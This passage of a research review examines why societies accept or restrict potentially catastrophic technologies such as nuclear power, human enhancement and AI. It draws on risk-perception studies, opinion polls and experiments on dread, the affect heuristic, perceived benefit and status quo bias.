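# Why societies accept or restrict technologies that could cause catastrophe

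## What it means to be willing to restrict a dangerous technology

Countries of similar wealth and scientific skill often treat the same dangerous technology in opposite ways. France built most of its electricity supply on nuclear reactors. Italy gave up its four reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Its parliament passed a law preparing a return to nuclear power only in September 2026 (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). Since the technology is the same in both countries, the difference must come from how people judge it or from how institutions turn those judgements into law. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied these causes since about 1970, first for nuclear power and later for genetically modified food, artificial intelligence and other technologies.

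A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes deaths or damage on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Surveys about such risks tend to conflate five things that can vary independently. For example, a woman who lives near the site of a proposed reactor may worry about it. Her worry is a feeling, and covers how often she thinks about the reactor and how much the thought troubles her. Her perceived risk is her judgement of how harmful the reactor is, regardless of the measured figures, so she can think an accident fairly likely without worrying much about it. Her perceived benefit is her judgement of how useful the reactor is.

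A person finds a risk acceptable if she thinks no further safety measures are worth their cost. She may therefore find a large risk acceptable if reducing it would be ruinously expensive, and a tiny one unacceptable if a cheap valve would remove it. She supports a restriction if she thinks the state should impose it on everybody. The restriction itself is a binding rule made by a legislature, a regulator or a referendum, sometimes without majority support.

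People can support restricting a technology even if they worry little about it. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults about AI. It estimated that 72% of the public worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, yet 70% wanted a regulator like the one for food and drugs and 51% supported a pause on some AI research.

Most studies cannot detect a gap like that because they measure only one side of it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that 88% of the questions in 189 opinion studies concerned beliefs and evaluations, 4% emotions and 7% behaviour. A headline saying that people "fear" a technology is therefore probably based on a question about their beliefs.

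Research on why these attitudes differ uses a further set of terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dread | The gut fear that people attach to risks they see as fatal, uncontrollable and able to kill many at once |
| Affect heuristic | Judging both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling about a thing |
| Past benefits | Gains a society has already had from a technology, or from technology in general, as distinct from gains it expects |
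| Status quo bias | A preference for what already exists because it already exists |
| Perceived control | The belief that someone (oneself, engineers or government) can keep a risk within bounds |
| Precautionary measure | A protective step that someone takes before anyone has shown harm |
| Thermostatic opinion | Public demand for a policy that falls as government supplies more of it, and rises as government supplies less |

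### From disclosure to a ban

Restrictions range from mild to total. The mildest is a disclosure rule, which makes a developer publish what it knows about hazards but lets it continue its work. Under a licensing requirement, nobody may build or sell the technology until a regulator agrees, usually on conditions about design, testing and monitoring. A slowdown caps the pace or scale of work. A moratorium stops the work for a period, or until developers meet some condition, and a ban stops it with no end date.

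People can support some of these restrictions and oppose others. In the Rethink Priorities poll, support dropped by 19 points between regulation and a pause, so a sizeable group must have wanted regulation without backing a pause. Someone who wants a ban may also oppose a licensing system, because a licence makes the technology legal. Italy's new nuclear law moves towards such a system. It authorises no plant but gives the government twelve months to write the rules for one, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). Where a technology is already banned, the question "Do you want more regulation?" is therefore ambiguous.

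### Wanting a technology and wanting it restricted

It is tempting to read support for rules as dislike of the technology. The best recent test of that reading concerns human enhancement, meaning implants and gene edits that change how a body or mind performs. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, surveyed 5,556 US adults in October 2025. Each respondent read one vignette, a short description of an invented but plausible product, and the researchers randomised four of its features:

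- the benefit: younger-looking skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or better memory and concentration;
- the method: an implant, a gene edit that stops with the patient, or a gene edit that children inherit;
- the purpose: restoring a normal capacity, or pushing it beyond normal;
- the side effects: a 1% chance of something mild and temporary, such as a rash, or a 1% chance of something severe and lasting, such as neurological damage.

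Respondents then said whether they would adopt the product if they could get it today, and set a slider from 0 (legal, no rules) to 10 (a complete ban).

About 53% of respondents would adopt the intervention. Severe side effects, such as brain damage, lowered that share by 5.2 percentage points. Describing the same intervention as enhancing instead of restorative lowered it by about as much, 5.5 points.

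On the slider, 43.5% chose strict regulation, with clinical trials and ethical oversight, and 32.4% chose moderate regulation. Only about 3% wanted no rules, and about 6% wanted a ban. These totals alone prove that many people want both the technology and regulation of it. Roughly 76% chose moderate or strict rules, and only 47% were non-adopters. Even if every non-adopter were among the 76%, the remaining 29% of the sample would have to be adopters, which is more than half of all adopters. Immordino and colleagues write in their abstract that most would-be adopters favour *strict* regulation. Their figures do not seem to support this, since less than half of the whole sample chose strict regulation and adopters were the most lenient group.

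People may also refuse a product themselves without wanting to ban it. In the health and productivity vignettes, about 28% of respondents would refuse the product whatever the benefit, but only about 13% of that group wanted to ban it for everyone else.

Compared with an implant, an inheritable gene edit made people slightly more willing to adopt a product and also slightly more inclined to regulate it, though the second effect was statistically borderline. Respondents had the most ethical concern about the memory and concentration products but wanted them regulated the least, rating desired regulation about one point lower on the slider than for the cosmetic products. They were also more willing to subsidise them. The researchers attribute this to concern about unequal access, which a restriction would not reduce. If they are right, ethical concern in a survey is a poor measure of whether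 people want a technology restricted.

The distinction probably carries over to catastrophic technologies. In a 2026 survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and ScienceBlog reports that 43% of those who expected a very positive impact agreed. The 6% figure for a ban is less likely to carry over, because the side effects in the vignettes fell on people who had chosen the product, while a reactor accident or an escaped pathogen harms people who made no such choice. The slider may also have lowered the figure, because only one of its eleven points stood for a ban, while three stood for strict regulation.

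### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about why people accept or restrict a technology rest on four kinds of study, and they do not support equally strong conclusions.

The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) found that people who believed more strongly in the benefits of science saw slightly less danger in nuclear energy and GM food. On five-point scales, one extra point of belief went with about 0.2 points less perceived danger. Trust in science might make reactors seem safer, or dislike of reactors might lower someone's trust in science. The Board does not claim a cause in either direction, since a correlational survey can show who holds which view but not whether one view leads to the other.

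A randomised vignette study assigns texts to respondents at random, so a difference in answers between groups must come from the difference in text or from luck, and a large sample keeps the effect of luck small. The study can therefore establish causation, but only for stated answers to a description. In the enhancement experiment, 71% of respondents had never heard of such technologies or knew little about them. The sample came from a commercial provider that filled census quotas, and random assignment supports the comparison between vignettes much better than it supports the 53% figure.

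Natural experiments add some realism. An accident, a new law or an administrative boundary exposes some people to a change but not others, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Researchers subtract the change in opinion among unexposed people from the change among exposed people. If support for reactors falls by 12 points near an accident and by 4 points far away, the estimated effect of living nearby is a drop of 8 points. This estimate is valid only if support would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the accident. It also leaves out any effect the accident had on the whole country, which may be larger.

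Historical comparison is the only one of the four methods that examines laws directly. It compares whole countries or technologies and traces what came before each decision. It can refute simple theories. For example, if two countries were equally alarmed and only one banned the technology, alarm was not sufficient for a ban. It cannot measure how much each factor mattered, because there are only a handful of cases and they differ in dozens of ways.

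### Why answers about rare catastrophes are fragile

Many people form an opinion on whether a technology might end civilisation only when an interviewer asks them. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" when Pew offers it. If a survey leaves out that option, those people are counted as supporters or opponents.

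Other answer options affect survey results in the same way. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys on AI, all with random samples. Many people chose a middle answer when there was one, as 37% did in Pew's survey, which reduced the share of positive answers. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

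Prompting has a bigger effect. When pollsters asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival, 73% said somewhat or very concerned. Roser infers that most Americans believe the risk exists, which is somewhat hasty because worry and perceived risk are different. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, instead asked 300 people online to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The question did not mention AI, and about 24% named it. Some of the gap comes from the different samples and dates, and a person can fear AI and still rank three other things above it. Even so, a concern that people raise mainly when asked about it is unlikely to decide many votes.

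Poll responses may also reflect a statement's wording rather than respondents' views on the issue. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cautions that this may be true of the much-polled statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who disagrees might think AI is harmless, or might think only that nuclear war is more urgent.

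Some people also misread numerical statements of risk. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites a test in which 20% of German and US participants could not pick the biggest risk out of 1%, 5% and 10%. Almost 30% could not when the options were 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes how the "1 in X" format can mislead readers, who see that 700 is larger than 500 and conclude that 1 in 700 is the larger risk.

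People's estimates of extinction risk can change greatly with how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 912 US college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with the same pool, it showed participants reference odds, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team.

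The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Either way, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a very reliable measure of what the public believes. Comparisons between groups or between years are safer, provided everyone answered the same question in the same format. Immordino and colleagues took a similar precaution by fixing the chance of side effects at 1% in every vignette and varying only their severity, partly because respondents interpret small probabilities so inconsistently.

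## How people weigh the risks and benefits of a technology

If people's answers about rare catastrophes change with the wording of the question, researchers can study their behaviour instead. People keep driving, mining and flying although these activities kill some of them every year, so their behaviour may show how much risk they accept in return for how much benefit. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this in 1969 in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, where he argued that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial, error and correction. If he was right, researchers can infer the acceptable level of risk directly from accident records.

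### Acceptable risk from accident records

Starr estimated the risk of death and the money value of the benefit for a range of activities, and plotted one against the other. He drew three conclusions, all of them hedged:

- The public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.
- The risk people tolerate rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous.
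- The death rate from disease seems to act as a yardstick for how much other risk people will accept.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and got different curves. Starr had concluded that the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, based partly on evidence that miners earned more in more dangerous mines. Miners would be paid even if the work were perfectly safe, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the basic job. Risk then rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. For voluntary activities in general, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8 instead of 3.

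Starr had only four data points for involuntary activities, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because an earthquake has no benefit to plot. The other three gave an exponent of about 6, though a curve fitted to three points is weak evidence. Doubling the benefit would multiply the tolerated risk by 8 under Starr's rule, by about 3.5 under the voluntary refit and by 64 under the involuntary one. The refitted curves cross, so they do not support a constant thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

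Even with better data, tolerating a risk is not the same as accepting it. A family may live beside a chemical works because it cannot afford to move, and many early smokers did not know what cigarettes did to them. Both can appear content in accident records, which show the actual risk but not the risk people thought they were taking. For example, Otway and Cohen questioned Starr's interpretation of the spread of driving as a judgement that it had become safe enough. Disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could now afford it.

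### Asking people directly

In 1978 a group of psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein put Starr's question to people instead. Their 76 participants came from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. In 2013 two psychologists at Columbia University repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, kept the original 30 activities and technologies, which range from bicycles to nuclear power, and nearly all the original wording. The method has four steps:

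1. Some participants rank the 30 items by their risk of death and the others rank them by their benefit to society. They give the lowest item a score of 10 and score the rest in proportion, so that 20 means twice as risky or twice as beneficial.
2. All participants say whether each item could be riskier, is acceptable as it stands, or is too risky. Anyone who answers "too risky" also fills in how many times safer it would have to be.
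3. All participants rate each item on nine seven-point scales. These cover how voluntary the risk is, how immediate, how well the people exposed know it, how well science knows it, how controllable it is, how new, whether it kills people singly or many at once, how much gut dread it arouses, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
4. The researchers average the answers for each item and look for patterns across the 30 averages.

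The second step is the most relevant to restriction. Participants read in the instructions that an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so those who clicked "too risky" were asking for something close to a law.

An item's risk adjustment factor is how many times safer it would have to be for a participant to find it acceptable. An item that is acceptable as it is gets a factor of 1, and one that could be three times riskier and still be acceptable gets one third. Dividing the perceived risk by the average factor gives the acceptable risk. In 2013 nuclear power had a perceived risk of 64 and a factor of 2.5, so its acceptable risk was about 25.5. The table compares nuclear power with motor vehicles.

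| 2013 averages | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | 58 | 60 |
| Perceived risk | 64 | 50 |
| Times safer it would have to be | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Acceptable risk | 25.5 | 6.3 |
| Gut dread (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Kills many at once (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Controllable by the person exposed (1 to 7) | 2.19 | 4.41 |

Participants thought nuclear power and cars were about equally beneficial. They saw nuclear power as riskier and dreaded it far more, but they wanted a much bigger proportional cut in the risk of cars, so their greater dread did not go with a greater demand for safety.

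The size of that contrast is less certain than its direction. The factors in the table come from the 33 people who had rated risks. The other 42, who had rated benefits, gave factors of 2.7 for nuclear power and 4.7 for motor vehicles. Across all items, two thirds of the judgements were "acceptable", which counts as 1, so an average of 7.9 probably depends on a minority who gave very large numbers. Skiing got a factor of 12.1 despite a modest perceived risk of 29, though Americans are unlikely to want it made twelve times safer.

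The surveys contradict Starr's claim that society had already found the right balance by trial and error. If it had, people should be broadly satisfied with existing risks, but in 1978 participants called the risk too high in half of all their judgements. By 2013 the share had fallen to about a quarter. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the more likely reason for the drop is that accident and death rates fell, though the League members surveyed in 1978 may also have been more safety-minded than the 2013 online sample.

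### Dread and unfamiliarity

The nine scales overlap. In the 2013 averages, items that people encountered involuntarily were also items they could not control, and risks that scientists understood poorly were also poorly understood by the people exposed to them. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that reproduce most of such a pattern. Two scores accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine scales in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

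One factor is dread. In 2013 it combined gut dread with four other characteristics of a risk: it kills many people at once, the person exposed cannot control it, it is likely to be fatal, and people do not choose it. The other factor is unfamiliarity, which combined risks that are new, delayed and poorly understood. The two factors were less clearly separated in 1978 than textbooks suggest. The gut-dread scale was tied slightly more closely to the unfamiliarity factor than to the other one, and the original researchers called their factors "technological risk" and "severity". The clearer separation emerged in later studies with more scales and more hazards.

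Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the more laypeople wanted its risk reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the number of deaths in an average year. Laypeople could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they based their judgements of risk on more than that number.

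It is less clear whether people dread a hazard more when they expect it to kill more people. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed the average ratings that 175 people gave to 84 products, technologies and activities in the late 1970s. Hazards that respondents expected to kill more people got higher ratings for risk but not for dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that making a technology statistically safer may do little to increase public support. But when they sorted the hazards into three bands by expected deaths as a check, dread did rise with deaths, so their claim that mortality does not explain dread "at all" is too strong. In both analyses, dread was related to effects on future generations and the potential to kill many people at once.

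Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat an accident in an unfamiliar, poorly understood technology as a sign of trouble to come. People may learn almost nothing new about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but a reactor accident with no deaths can change what they believe about every other reactor. Slovic and colleagues used this idea to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which caused no immediate deaths but badly damaged the American nuclear industry.

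People do not always see unfamiliar things as riskier. In 2013 the less familiar items on the list had lower perceived risk, once Fox-Glassman and Weber allowed for dread. Much of this effect probably comes from the choice of items, with handguns, smoking and police work at the familiar end and food colouring at the other. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unfamiliarity in 1978. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth out of 30 on unfamiliarity, but only handguns had a higher perceived risk. People can come to think that a technology's dangers are well understood and still dread it.

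The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety was also much weaker in 2013 than in the original 1978 study. In 1978 the correlation was 0.75 among participants who had rated benefits and 0.66 among those who had rated risks. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) In 2013 the figures were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance with 30 items. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, but a risk adjustment factor of about 1, meaning that the average participant would leave them as they were. The 1978 finding that people accept more risk from more beneficial activities did not replicate either.

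By contrast, the order in which people ranked the items barely changed over the 35 years between the studies, even though the samples were quite different. The rank correlation was 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. The link between seeing something as dangerous and wanting something done about it was less stable. Both samples were small, and the 2013 one leaned Democratic. Even so, a theory of restriction depends on that link, and the evidence for it is weaker than the fame of the 1978 study suggests.

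### Why the factors describe averages better than people

The two factors account for 84% of the variation between average ratings, but that figure leaves out the differences between individuals, who disagreed a good deal. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the 2013 participants scored between 0.24 and 0.42 on eight of the nine scales.

An invented example shows how averaging can hide this. Suppose the true public averages for dread and for killing many people at once have a correlation of 0.9 across technologies. Suppose also that three quarters of the variation in any one person's ratings is personal, caused by her history, her mood or a careless click, and that these personal parts are unrelated between the two scales. The correlation across one person's ratings will be only about 0.22. Averaging the ratings of 75 people nearly cancels out the personal parts and raises the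 correlation to about 0.87, which makes the theory look powerful even though the lower figure is also correct.

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 participants rate 24 activities and technologies, including nine new ones that reflect current concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again in the average ratings, but the researchers found only modest support for them in the individual ratings.

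One of the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's main objections to this research was its reliance on averages. Its founders had conceded part of the point early on. Slovic and colleagues wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map" of hazards, and described other researchers' work sorting people into four types. Some people attended mainly to benefits and some mainly to risks. A third type saw trade-offs, and considered some activities both risky and valuable. The fourth type had polarised views, and thought that whatever was beneficial was also safe.

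How much the objection matters depends on what is being explained. A law covers everybody, so the average citizen's view of reactors and food colouring is a reasonable place to start in explaining why a country regulates them differently. The factors are much less useful for explaining why one voter wants a reactor closed and her neighbour does not.

### Why people who see more benefit see less risk

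The more useful people think a technology is, the less dangerous they often judge it to be. People who think nuclear power is dangerous, for example, tend to doubt that it is useful. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because nobody has much reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

The 1978 study seems to contradict this, since it found little systematic relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Nor did Fox-Glassman and Weber find one. Their 30 averages include every combination:

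| 2013 averages | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 45 | 75 |
| Handguns | 77 | 26 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 70 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 17 |

But these averages could not have shown how each person's judgements of risk and benefit were related. Each participant in 2013 rated either risks or benefits, never both. If a supporter of nuclear power rates its benefit at 80 and its risk at 30, and an opponent rates its benefit at 30 and its risk at 80, both averages are 55 and don't show that each person rated one high and the other low. In the study by Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, every participant rated both, and the individual data showed a very strong inverse relation.

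Gregory and Mendelsohn analyzed average ratings of hazards, holding constant factors such as expected deaths and effects on future generations. They found that hazards with more personal or economic benefit got lower ratings for both dread and risk. They suggest that people's risk ratings are net judgments, with some of the benefit already subtracted. If so, a planner who weighs survey ratings of risk against benefits is counting some of the benefits twice.

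A more popular explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit by their overall feeling about a technology. One they feel good about seems useful and safe, and one they feel bad about seems useless and dangerous. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, they put participants under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit became stronger. In the second, they gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit and checked whether their judgement of the other changed.

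In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each that described either its risk or its benefit as high or low, and rated everything again. The affect heuristic predicts that a text about risk will also move ratings of benefit in the opposite direction, and that a text about benefit will do the same to ratings of risk.

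| What the text described | Predicted effect on the other judgement | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Reading that a technology was dangerous made people rate it about a point less useful, although the text did not mention its uses. The fourth prediction failed because the low-benefit texts convinced people that the technologies were less useful but did not make them seem riskier.

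Efendic and colleagues offer two explanations for this failure. One is that low benefit may be too dull to arouse a feeling. The text on natural gas, for instance, said that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors, which is unlikely to upset anybody. The other is that people may sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. The failure is also hard to reconcile with Gregory and Mendelsohn's idea of a net rating, under which a technology with the same hazards and less benefit should score worse.

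The experiment shows that information about a technology's risks can change how people judge its benefits, and vice versa, but not that feeling is the reason, because neither Finucane nor the replicators measured whether a change in feeling came between the information and the judgement. Efendic and colleagues note a simpler possibility, that people read "risky" as roughly "bad" and "beneficial" as roughly "good".

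A Swedish survey complicates the idea that the inverse relation comes from quick gut reactions, because the relation should then be weaker among people who like to think hard. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked 3,228 Swedes to judge the harms and benefits of pesticides, food additives, vaccines and two uses of gene technology. They also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thought. Among people who scored high on it, perceived harm and benefit to humans were inversely related for all five technologies, with correlations from −0.39 to −0.60. Among low scorers the relation was positive, from 0.34 to 0.44. This pattern was the reverse of what Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected.

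The result for the low scorers may be an artefact. Of the 30 statements that measured need for cognition, 18 were negative, so agreeing with them lowered the score. Someone who strongly agreed with every statement would score 78, well within the low group, whose cutoff was about 87. People who agree with everything would also tend to rate both harm and benefit highly, and that alone would produce a positive correlation. The low group's ratings fit this explanation, since harm and benefit both averaged around 7 on an 11-point scale for every technology.

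The high scorers' results are harder to explain as the product of a quick feeling. They thought the most, yet their judgements of risk and benefit were clearly opposed. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking have firmer views and use their thinking to make those views consistent. The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit is much better established than the claim that it comes from a quick feeling.

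### From perceived benefit to support for restriction

One could argue from these findings that promoters of a new technology can reduce the demand for rules by advertising its benefits. The more benefit people see in a technology, the less risk they see in it, and the less risk they see, the less they want it restricted. Gregory and Mendelsohn similarly suggested that promoters might do better by stressing benefits than by relying only on assurances that the risks are small.

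Experimental evidence supports the first step, but the effect is modest. The high-benefit texts lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale, measured immediately after reading. Participants heard only one side, whereas people in a real political dispute would also hear the other.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Slovic and colleagues found that dread correlated with demand for strict regulation. Perceived risk correlated with the wish for more safety in 1978 but not in 2013. These correlations don't establish cause, since a person who already wants nuclear power banned has an obvious reason to describe it as risky.

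There is also a gap between the two steps, because many people want both a technology and rules for it, as Immordino and colleagues found for human enhancement. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a standard model of when people take a risk:

willingness to take the risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* is the weight a person puts on risk. If extra benefit also lowers perceived risk, it raises willingness through both terms. But the formula only covers whether to take a risk, not who should set the conditions.

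O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) tested the last step of the argument directly in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In May 2021, they asked 3,524 US adults whether AI would benefit them personally and whether it would benefit society. They then asked whether respondents supported its use, whether someone should "carefully manage" it, and whether the government should regulate it. The questions covered AI in general and six applications, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

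People who saw more benefit in AI were much more likely to support its use. Perceived benefit had far less effect on whether they wanted AI managed or regulated, and this pattern held broadly across the applications studied. Support for rules depended more on demographics and on cultural values such as individualism and distrust of technology. When the researchers removed the direct influence of those values from their statistical model, it explained 8% of the variation in support for regulation, down from 20%, and 46% of the variation in support for use, down from 47%.

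Some groups even showed the opposite of the pattern the argument predicts. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI but were also more likely to want it regulated. Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit and wanted less regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a master's-level AI course, most of whom worked in computing. On five-point scales, these students were about a point more positive than the public about AI's benefits and its use, but the two groups supported government regulation about equally.

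This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that enthusiasm for a technology turns people against regulating it. However, the survey did not ask how risky people thought AI was in general, so it could not test the part of the argument that involves perceived risk. The model also assumes that perceived benefit affects support for regulation, not the reverse. Finally, the answers date from May 2021, before ChatGPT, when most people had little direct experience of AI from which to judge its benefits.

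The survey also asked about regulation rather than a moratorium or a ban. Someone who expects large benefits from AI loses little if a regulator makes it safer, and may gain if the rules make it safe enough to use, but a ban would deny her those benefits. Perceived benefit might therefore weaken support for a ban much more than support for licensing.

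## How benefits already received change attitudes

The benefits in these surveys were mostly ones that people expected or had just read about. People may judge a technology differently once they have benefited from it for years. A technology's past benefits can be much larger or smaller than the benefits people still expect from it. Coal has large past benefits because it powered the first industrial economies, though many people now expect little more good from it. Fusion power has large expected benefits but no past ones.

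Past benefits are easy to confuse with familiarity and mere age. Familiarity is how well people know a technology, whether or not they have benefited from it. A family under a flight path knows aircraft well even if it never flies. Mere age is how long a technology has existed, and it can affect the attitudes of people who have never encountered the technology. Feifer's *This One Question Predicts How You Feel About New Technology* reports that the psychologists Smiley and Fisher cite an experiment in which people rated acupuncture more favourably when they read that it was 2,000 years old instead of 200. Useful technologies tend to spread and last, so past benefits, familiarity and age usually occur together. If people in a survey prefer older technologies, any of the three could be the reason.

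An experiment could isolate the effect of past benefits. Researchers could describe the same reactor design, with the same age and accident record, to all participants. They would tell a random half that it had supplied a fifth of the country's electricity and the other half that it had only ever run as a research plant, and then ask how strictly the government should regulate it. No published experiment appears to have done this for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

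The nearest experiments varied something else. Efendic and colleagues varied what people read about a technology's usefulness, but they measured perceived risk and not support for rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of proposed AI regulations that differed in their purpose, in who wrote them and in whether they were national or international. The claim that past benefits make people less willing to restrict a dangerous technology therefore rests on indirect evidence, for four ways in which it could happen:

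- The technology becomes part of normal life, and people stop asking whether it should exist.
- Removing it feels like a loss, whereas blocking a new technology only means going without a gain.
- Workers, firms and users acquire a stake in it and resist rules that would cost them something.
- Gains from earlier technologies give people a general faith in new ones.

Normality, loss and stakes protect technologies that already exist. Only a general faith in technology could help one that nobody has used yet.

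### Becoming part of normal life

The best-known evidence on normality comes from *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022), which reports four studies with 2,454 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study, about 400 people read about aerogel, a real but obscure ultralight material. A random half read that aerogel dated from 15 years before their birth, and the other half read that it dated from 15 years after, so a participant born in 1980 saw either 1965 or 1995. Everyone read that aerogel was now in wide use, then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive).

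People rated aerogel more favourably when they thought it was older than they were. The gap between the groups was a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25), or about a quarter of a point on the scale. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the earlier date would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment at Stanford University with 396 people and did not find a reliable effect. The difference was 0.11 points in the same direction (*d* = 0.10, *p* = 0.33). This is limited evidence against the original, because a sample of that size had only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25, and the confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.30) includes the original result. About 70 of Wu's participants had also heard of aerogel and may not have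 believed the date. Averaging the two studies gives an effect of about 0.17, which is small, and the true effect could be smaller still if journals are more likely to publish positive results.

Wu also reanalysed the original data by age. The fitted gap was about half a point for a 20-year-old and zero for a 60-year-old. In the "after" group, a 20-year-old read that aerogel was five years old, while a 60-year-old read that it was 45 years old. Perhaps participants were wary of very recent inventions rather than of inventions made after they were born. The age pattern was statistically borderline, though, and did not appear in the new data.

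Smiley and Fisher attribute their result to status quo bias, but readers may also have a sensible reason to think better of a material that has been in wide use for 60 years: they can infer that nobody found a reason to withdraw it in that time. Fisher made a similar point in *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (Nautilus, 2022), saying that favouring older things lets people see over time what is worth keeping. The aerogel text listed no benefits, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of age and normality, and only weak evidence about the effect of past benefits.

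In the other three studies, participants rated real technologies, and their age when each was invented strongly predicted their opinion of it. Fisher told Nautilus that scepticism rose gradually with a person's age when the technology arrived. These studies are correlational because researchers cannot randomly assign birth years.

In December 2019 two other American psychologists gave 1,500 US adults a list of technologies and social changes. Participants ticked the ones they had grown up with and the ones they blamed for the decline of today's youth. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to blame something they had grown up without. The researchers compared items rated by the same person, so general gloom about the young cannot explain the gap. Recent inventions could inflate it, however, because few participants had grown up with them and many people blame them. When the researchers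 allowed for differences between the items, the gap shrank to about 4 points. The question also assumed that young people were in decline.

Growing up with a technology seems to soften people's judgement of it without reversing it. About 74% of the sample blamed social media, compared with 66% of those who had grown up with it.

Some people react to age in the opposite way. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) found that people who are comfortable with change rated long-standing things less favourably. People also often rate new products above similar older ones. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* explains that people stop choosing an option after one bad experience and never learn whether they were just unlucky, so older options collect undeserved bad reputations. This explanation applies only when people can stop using something, as they can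 with a restaurant but hardly with the power grid.

The most relevant evidence about a technology that could cause catastrophe is from Japan. *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* describes research in which Japanese people's perceptions of nuclear risk stayed the same from 1983 to 2007, despite 25 years of electricity from reactors. Over the same period, people got used to other technologies that had low risks and high benefits.

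### Losing a benefit and going without one

In laboratory experiments, people often want more money to give up an object than others will pay to get it. Psychologists usually attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If loss aversion extends to technologies, people will resist the removal of an old one more than the blocking of a new one.

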